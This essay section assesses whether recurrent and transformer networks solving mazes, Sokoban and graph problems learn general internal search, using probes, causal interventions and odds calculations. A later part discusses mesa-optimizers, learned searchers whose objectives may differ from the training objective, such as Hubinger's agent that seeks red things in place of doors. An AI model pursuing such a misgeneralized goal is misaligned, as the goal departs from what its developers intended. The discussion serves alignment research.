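A convolutional maze solver can extend its marks over dozens of passes. To check whether HRM does the same, Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, read out its answer after each of its 16 passes. After the first pass, 24.7% of the answers contained a valid route from start to goal. After the second, 88.7% did, and the share then levelled off near 93%.

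This is too fast for a flood that advances one square per layer. Each pass has 24 attention layers, so floods from both ends could cover at most 48 steps in one pass and 96 in two, but every route is longer than 110. Dead-end filling could finish sooner if the side branches were short, but it would leave loops, and these mazes can have more than one valid route. HRM must therefore move some information by more than one square per layer. It might merge stored segments, as some transformers without recurrence do, or use a front that jumps several squares at a time. The answers after each pass are not enough to tell which method it uses.

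The states plotted in AIR do not look like a spreading front either. Shen and colleagues decoded both states, H and L, after every update. H always gave a complete candidate answer, even when it was wrong. L left some squares undecided, and which squares were undecided changed between updates. A front would have left a growing region of settled squares behind it.

One reason for this is how HRM is trained. After every pass, training compares HRM's answer with the whole solution and adjusts the weights to improve that answer. Training does not trace later errors back into earlier passes, so it does not reward a pass for leaving a half-finished flood that the next pass could complete. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks, by contrast, may have many more passes before training scores their answer. Recurrence allows both to spread information outward gradually, but HRM's training does little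 to encourage this.

Averages over many puzzles can also make progress look more gradual than it is. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM's average error on Sudoku fell smoothly from pass to pass. In individual puzzles, the error usually dropped at first, stayed level for many passes, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. They argue that the network guesses at complete solutions more than it refines one. Their evidence comes from Sudoku, which often takes more passes to solve than the mazes, but the same caution applies to any average curve that resembles a steadily growing plan.

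Rodrigues and Kang also tested which state holds the route. Replacing L with the L state from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onward. Replacing H had little effect until the last pass, where it lowered the share by 26 points. On Sudoku, H held the developing solution instead. Setting L to zero for a single pass on mazes never reduced the share by more than 4.5 points, so the network recovers much better from a missing route than from a wrong one. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional network recovered from a wrong state nearly every time, but it was tested on smaller mazes and with its whole state replaced.

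In Sokoban, much of the evidence for plans comes from probes, so it matters whether a network uses the information that a probe reads. HRM gives a warning here. For mazes, Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on properties such as whether a square is on the route and whether the route is valid. Each probe picks out a direction w in the 512 numbers z, and the researchers removed whatever lay along it:

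z′ = z − (z · w) w, with w scaled to length 1.

Removing these directions did about as little damage as removing random ones. Some of the probes may have detected little. The probe for valid routes was 95.7% accurate on H and 92.1% on L, but about 93% of the final routes were valid, so unless the test data were balanced, labeling every route "valid" would be about as accurate.

The null result is also limited because a network may store the same fact along several directions, so that removing one leaves the others. The Sokoban experiments added probe directions instead of removing them, and random directions worked much less well than probe directions. The HRM result therefore does not undermine the Sokoban findings, but it shows that accurate probes need a causal test in each new network.

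### Holding a whole frontier in one vector

Another kind of recurrent transformer uses its final vector, called a "continuous thought", directly as its next input. Language models normally convert that vector into a word first, but this kind produces no words until it begins its answer.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use such vectors for breadth-first search on a graph with one-way connections. If D is the greatest distance between connected vertices, D thoughts are enough to decide whether one vertex can reach another. The idea is that one vector can hold many vertices at once. In simplified form, with e(v) as the vector for vertex v and Sₖ as the set of vertices found after k thoughts,

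tₖ = Σ e(v), summed over all v in Sₖ,

and the next set, Sₖ₊₁, adds every vertex one connection away from Sₖ.

Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The first vector holds A, the second holds A, B and C, and the third holds all five. The search advances on both branches at once, whereas a model that writes one vertex at a time would have to choose between B and C.

This is a flood fill on the graph. It advances by one connection per thought, but a connection can join any two vertices, wherever they appear in the input. A network can therefore produce a wave without convolution if its design and training lead it to expand a frontier. The flood fill is slower than joining segments, which doubles its reach in each round.

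The paper contrasts its D thoughts with the best result then known for written steps, which needed a number of steps proportional to n² for n vertices. Fewer written steps can be enough, because a depth-first search enters each vertex once and backs out of it at most once, so it writes fewer than 2n vertices. The two-layer construction in the previous section carries out such a search, though under its own assumptions about width and precision.

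*MUX* (2026) proves the related result that there is a sequence of vectors from which one can recover both the current frontier and all the vertices found so far. This is unsurprising, because a vector with one number per vertex can record any set of vertices. It is less obvious that training would find such a code, but *Reasoning by Superposition* reports that it does, without any training signal for exploring several paths at once.

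### Testing for a frontier

The most direct test is in Cheng and Zhang's *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026). They trained small four-layer transformers on lists of statements such as "A is B", each representing a one-way connection between two vertices. The question names a starting vertex and two candidates, only one of which is reachable from the start. Training problems needed three to six steps, and test problems needed seven to twelve.

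They compared five versions of the same transformer. One answers immediately, and one first writes out the shortest path. Another reads six identical filler tokens, which add computation but no feedback. The last two use six continuous thoughts. In one of these, the bottleneck model, the final answer can draw only on the thoughts, not on the original statements. Every version except the first did well on problems of the length it was trained on. On longer problems, the two with continuous thoughts did best, and the one that wrote out its path did worst.

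To test whether the thoughts encode a search, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed in two connections at a chosen depth, which switched the correct answer. They copied one thought from the changed problem into a run on the original and checked whether the model's answer switched. If the search moves outwards from the start, a change close to the start should affect early thoughts, and a change further away only later ones. The bottleneck model showed this pattern clearly, the other model with continuous thoughts showed it less clearly, and the filler version did not show it.

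Six thoughts handled paths of up to twelve steps, so the front did not advance by exactly one connection per thought. The bottleneck model also did about as well with five or seven thoughts as with six. Each thought passes through four attention layers, so there is no reason to expect a fixed speed of one step per thought. Eight of the model's 20 components were enough to reproduce its answers in 90.9% of the test problems and to preserve most of the effect of copying thoughts.

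These experiments are stronger evidence for an outward search than for superposition. They show that distant connections affect later thoughts, but not that a single thought holds every vertex on the frontier. The thoughts do match the true frontiers, but this evidence is only correlational. Cheng and Zhang note that other researchers have found similar patterns in models without recurrence, and that the patterns do not always affect the answer. The bottleneck also partly explains the result, because when the answer can depend only on the thoughts, they have to contain whatever the model has found. The clearest front again appears in the design that leaves the model the fewest alternatives.

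### Language models that reason in text

An ordinary language model also applies the same layers for each new word, so long written reasoning is a form of recurrence. But the last layer's result returns to the first layer only as a written word. Attention gives each layer access to the internal activity from earlier words only at that same layer. Recording which of 64 squares a search has reached takes 64 bits, and a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17, so a single word cannot hold an arbitrary frontier.

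A model can search a graph by generating several words. It could write out a breadth-first search, listing the vertices at each distance in turn, or a depth-first search. Either search might be thorough, but the visible record would be a list or a trail rather than a wave spreading through the graph.

The poor result for written paths in Cheng and Zhang's test is weak evidence about large language models. Their model learned only from finished shortest paths, with no wrong turns or backtracking to imitate. It had to name the first vertex before writing any search, and it tended to choose that vertex based on how many connections it had going in and out. A model trained to explore in writing might do much better, and a larger one could look further ahead within its layers before writing the first word.

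The copying test would still work on such a model. A researcher could change one connection several steps from the start, copy the activity at each written word in turn from the changed run into the original, and record the first word where the copy alters the answer. If that word came later for more distant connections, the model would be searching outwards as it wrote. If copying at the first word already altered the answer, the model would have taken the distant connection into account before writing anything.

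## How much does wave-like spreading say about learned general search?

Fronts have appeared in networks with and without small kernels, and a method as narrow as dead-end filling produced at least one of them. Step 3 of the argument is that repeated convolutions should produce fronts with or without learned search. Step 4 is that fronts are therefore weak evidence of general search. Both steps depend on what counts as search and what makes it general. Evidence that a network searches is often not evidence that its method is general, and vice versa.

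### The parts of a search

In their 2025 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs:

1. a way to represent states;
2. a transition model, which gives the states that each action leads to;
3. a rule for choosing which states to expand, that is, whose successors to work out next;
4. a way to evaluate the resulting plans and choose one.

A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, expands the state with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. It then compares finished plans by their actual length.

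In a maze, flood fill has all four parts in a simple form. The states are squares, the transitions are moves between open neighbours, the whole frontier expands at once, and the first arrival at the goal marks the shortest route. Dead-end filling is harder to fit to the definition because it removes squares that cannot be on a route and never builds a candidate route. Two methods with similar fronts can therefore differ in whether they meet the definition.

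The DRC matches some components on the list better than others. Its extension kernels act as a transition model, its preference for straight routes helps decide what to expand, and competition between routes determines the choice. It matches the first component least well, because the path channels hold pieces of routes for individual boxes and the published account of them describes no complete future board.

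That mismatch does not settle whether the DRC searches. The essay *Searching for Search* argues that researchers do not really know what "search" covers and that possible search algorithms are more varied than the usual examples suggest.

### What makes a search general

A general search still works when the goal, the rules or the layout changes. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) distinguishes three grades of generalization: to new states, to new states and goals, and to new states, goals and problem sizes. Generalization to new rules would be a further grade.

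A network can follow new rules only if it has some way to find out what they are. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planning network that receives a description of the rules along with the current state and the goal. The DRC receives only the board, and its trained kernels encode how boxes move. If boxes could be pulled as well as pushed, the board would look the same. The agent might discover the change by accident, but its training never rewarded looking for such changes.

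### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer.

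Behaviour alone cannot show that a network has learned general search, because search is defined by what happens inside the system. A bottle cap, for example, is good at keeping water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching.

The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door. If it also searched well, it could pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

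Hubinger and colleagues expect architecture to affect whether mesa-optimizers arise. A table that learns each answer separately can never be one. Recurrent networks are more likely to become one, since they allow a wider range of computations and can store intermediate results. Weight sharing also matters because it is one of several constraints that push training towards simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simple. A general method for finding paths takes far fewer bits to write down than the directions through one long maze. With enough pressure towards short descriptions, training on a single maze might therefore produce a solver for all mazes. Pressure to finish quickly has the opposite effect, because it favours answers worked out during training over a search at run time.

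These hypotheses have no experimental support, and the earlier results on description length show that ordinary training does not reliably favour the shortest solution.

A toy model in the paper shows when search is worth learning. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options. It spends f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching on each problem, and divides the rest among N kinds of problem that each need a different policy. The total for each problem is

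(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Adding another bit of search is worthwhile when it takes fewer than N bits of training. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With five kinds of problem, the total is 200 − x, which is highest when there is no search. With 20 kinds, the total is 50 + x/2, so it is best to build as much search as possible during training.

The toy model assumes that nothing learned for one kind of problem helps with another. A shared kernel violates this assumption, because a weight that stops routes at walls is useful on every level and at every square. The DRC's 900,000 training levels therefore don't necessarily make N enormous. Weight sharing makes a local search easier to build, but it also makes general-purpose heuristics more useful, which reduces the need for search. The toy model does not determine which effect is larger.

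### What a front does to the odds

In terms of odds, the principle behind step 4 is

odds after = odds before × P(observation, given general search) / P(observation, given a narrow local routine).

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a network has learned general search and an 80% chance that it has learned a narrow local routine, which gives odds of 1 to 4.

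| Observation | Probability given general search | Probability given a narrow routine | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front appears | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| No front appears | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| The network passes a discriminating test | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The network fails that test | 20% | 80% | 6% |

With these figures, a missing front would be more informative than a visible one, though it would seldom happen.

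Step 3 limits how strongly a front can support general search. If narrow routines produce fronts 90% of the time, seeing one could raise a 20% belief in general search to only about 22%, even if general search always produced them. Step 4 applies even when fronts are rare. If general search produced fronts 10% of the time and narrow routines 9.5% of the time, a front would still raise the belief only to about 21%. A front in a transformer could therefore be good evidence that the network had learned to spread information locally but poor evidence of general search.

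Whether step 3 is true depends on what counts as a front. Small convolutions make some spreading nearly unavoidable, but it need not follow routes. If a front has to trace routes, the probability of seeing one given a narrow routine might be 60% instead of 90%. The belief would then rise from 20% to 28%, a larger change than before but still modest.

Two hypotheses are also too few for Sokoban, because a network might generate and evaluate plans but only for that game. Suppose the starting beliefs are 20% for general search, 40% for search specialised to Sokoban and 40% for a routine that evaluates nothing. Either kind of search would show backtracking 80% of the time, and the routine would show it 20% of the time. Observing backtracking then raises the probability of general search to 29% and of specialised search to 57%. General search is still half as likely as specialised search, and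 more evidence of the same kind would not change that ratio.

### Are these networks mesa-optimizers?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) take the strongest position, writing that their work answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite as evidence the DRC's planning process and a learned value function in the path channels, which measures how good each push is. The word "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from transformers that appear to fit a linear regression internally. Those transformers optimize something but do not pursue a goal through a series of actions.

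Taufeeque and colleagues have stronger evidence for the search than for the objective. Part of an objective is visible in the channels, where targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity. But the preference for short routes doesn't seem to come from a stored cost. The DRC could therefore be a planner without fully meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition, if "explicitly represented" is read strictly. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that they studied one architecture on one game, and that a transformer or another kind of network might learn a different algorithm.

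The research note on the 33×33 maze is more cautious about its network. It describes the network as a learned optimizer in a technical sense, because it can connect any two endpoints, but says its range of goals is too limited for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Even the technical sense is debatable, because dead-end filling doesn't compare candidate routes. However, each square it removes rules out every route through that square, so it does a good deal of optimization by Hubinger and colleagues' measure, which is how far a process narrows the options.

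Bush and colleagues set three conditions for saying that the DRC plans: it must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. They conclude that the DRC meets all three, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, a less puzzle-like environment. Agents must survive among predators and food sources that run out, and they see only part of their surroundings. The paper reports structured, planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents trained without a model of the environment. This extends the evidence beyond grid puzzles, but it does not answer Bush and colleagues' question, because good heuristics can also produce planning-like behaviour.

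### A cheap search is still a search

A good reply to the deflationary argument is that every algorithm is easier to learn in some architectures than in others, so an architectural explanation is available for any algorithm a network learns. If a network learns flood fill because small kernels make it easy to learn, the network still carries out a flood fill. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues call the network TreeQN an optimizer even though its designers built in the tree search, so training did not have to discover it.

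The reply is right about what such a network computes, and step 3 gives no reason to deny that the DRC searches. But step 4 is about what someone can infer from seeing a front, and the reply does not show that fronts are any less common among narrow routines.

One could turn the reply into a claim about the starting odds. If recurrence and weight sharing favour compact search procedures, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, search was fairly likely before anyone plotted the activity. Suppose knowing the architecture raises the starting belief in general search from 20% to 30%. Seeing a front then raises it to 31%, so nearly all the increase comes from the architecture.

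Even that increase is doubtful, because narrow search is simpler to implement than general search. A network trained on a single game only has to handle what varies between levels. The rules never vary, so the network can build them into its kernels, which takes less machinery than reading them from the input and applying them. The maze network also relied on the mazes having no loops.

If we accept the reply, "search" includes a flood fill with six weights, which also makes finding search in a network less worrying. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. They assume that a searching system will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

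### Better evidence than a front

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest support for general search. It treats the presence of search and its generality as separate questions, because a test that detects search well can be useless for showing that the search is general.

| Evidence | Separates search from a fixed routine? | Separates general from specialised search? | Maze networks | DRC in Sokoban |
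|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading alone | Hardly | No | Observed | Observed |
| Benefit from extra steps | Slightly | No | Observed | Observed |
| Causal interventions | Somewhat | No | Swaps of the whole internal state | Successful edits to plans |
| Backtracking | Fairly well | Hardly | Marks spread back from dead ends | Observed, with interventions |
| Altered levels | Well, if the change defeats shortcuts | Somewhat | Success on larger mazes, failure with loops | Partial success on larger levels, and examples with other changes |
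| Changed goals or rules | Only together with internal evidence | Well | Only new endpoints | Only new target positions |

Flood fill and dead-end filling both need more updates on larger mazes, so a network that runs either one will benefit from extra time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC "paces" at the start of some levels, moving in cycles that give it more computation, and that training encourages this. The extra computation is therefore worth a few penalized steps, but a slow routine would also gain from the delay, so pacing doesn't show what the network is computing.

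**Causal interventions.** As with HRM, a probe can predict well and still do poorly in a causal test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move using the direction from a probe for its movements, and succeeded only 20.7% of the time, well below the rate for the agent channels themselves. They think the probes rely partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Even a perfect intervention would show only that the plan affects behaviour, which would also be true of a network that retrieved a memorized route.

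**Backtracking.** Spreading alone does not require a routine to abandon a route it has marked, so the interventions on negative activity at walls are better evidence of search. However, the marks that spread back from dead ends in a maze look rather similar.

Bush and colleagues describe cases that require more than noticing a wall. In one level, the decoded plan first sends a box up through a corridor, but the agent cannot get below the box to push it. The plan then changes to a longer route. In another level, two boxes are heading for the same target, and one of them can reach only that target. The network assigns the other box a new target. These are qualitative examples from handcrafted levels, so they do not show how often the network catches such problems.

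AI agents have reproduced some of this work, but mostly the parts that do less to distinguish between explanations. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but not the paper's results or web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and worse on the findings about how plans develop and about interventions. They did not find that the network plans from both ends, but Taufeeque and colleagues independently support that finding from the weights, and the agents' failure to find it is not evidence against it.

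Bush and colleagues changed Sokoban levels in ways not seen in training. They removed the agent from the board, added boxes and targets, made walls appear across an obvious route, and made walls vanish to open a better one. They show examples in which the network still forms suitable plans. These examples are evidence against the network having memorized routes or using a routine that requires exactly four boxes.

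However, some of this robustness comes from convolution itself, which applies the same kernels to a fifth box as to the other four. Similarly, *GADAR* is built so that renaming the objects and actions in a problem cannot affect its choices, so a renaming test would not show how it plans. The most informative alterations are those that the architecture does not handle automatically, such as loops, which the maze network failed on.

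### Changing the goal or the rules

Maze networks accept new endpoints, and the DRC accepts new target positions. These are new goals only in a limited sense, because training varied both constantly. A stronger test would use a kind of goal that training never rewarded.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an Alignment Forum essay, explains why such a test would matter. If an AI system has an internal search that can work towards different goals, people who understood its internals could point that search at a goal they chose. In the comments, one reader objects that efficient systems rely on heuristics tied to a particular goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its table of solved endgames would be useless. One reply is that some heuristics depend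 only on the environment, such as straight-line distance in a maze, which helps with any destination.

Some of the DRC's kernels describe how a pushed box moves, which would be useful for any destination. Others start routes at targets, so they are useful for only one type of goal. The interventions described so far change the next move or the route, but not the goal. Researchers could write a false target into the network's internal channels and see whether a route grows towards it.

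*Searching for Goals* considers it infeasible to change the agent's goal in Sokoban, so it tries this on a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax. In this two-dimensional survival game, an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The study trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. It then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copies.

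The study attributes this apparent change of goal to reflexes that depend on goals, and concludes that the agent has no long-range reasoning that someone could redirect. Probes for the agent's current goal did no better on its internal activity than on the raw observation, and adding the probe directions to that activity did not redirect the agent. Each new reward also seemed to involve its own set of weights, with no common place to insert an arbitrary goal. The study covers only one agent and does not settle what the DRC would do.

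None of the maze or Sokoban experiments changes the rules after training, apart from the walls that appear and vanish. *GADAR* tests a network on new rules by using eight planning domains, each with its own rules, and leaving the tested domain out of training. The paper calls the network "search-free" because it chooses actions without a search program around it. The same is true of the DRC, so the label does not rule out a search inside the network. Success on new rules would show that a network is general, but researchers would still have to look inside it to find out whether it searches.

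A similar test is possible in Sokoban if the rules are part of the input. Three extra channels could indicate whether the player can pull boxes, whether a pushed box slides until something stops it, and whether the board's opposite edges connect, which gives eight versions of the game. Researchers could train a DRC on seven versions and test it on the eighth. A network that had learned a separate routine for each version would have no routine for the eighth. They could also train a second DRC on all eight to check that the architecture can learn the missing version. If the first network solved the eighth version, they could examine whether the channel for an added rule changes how routes extend.
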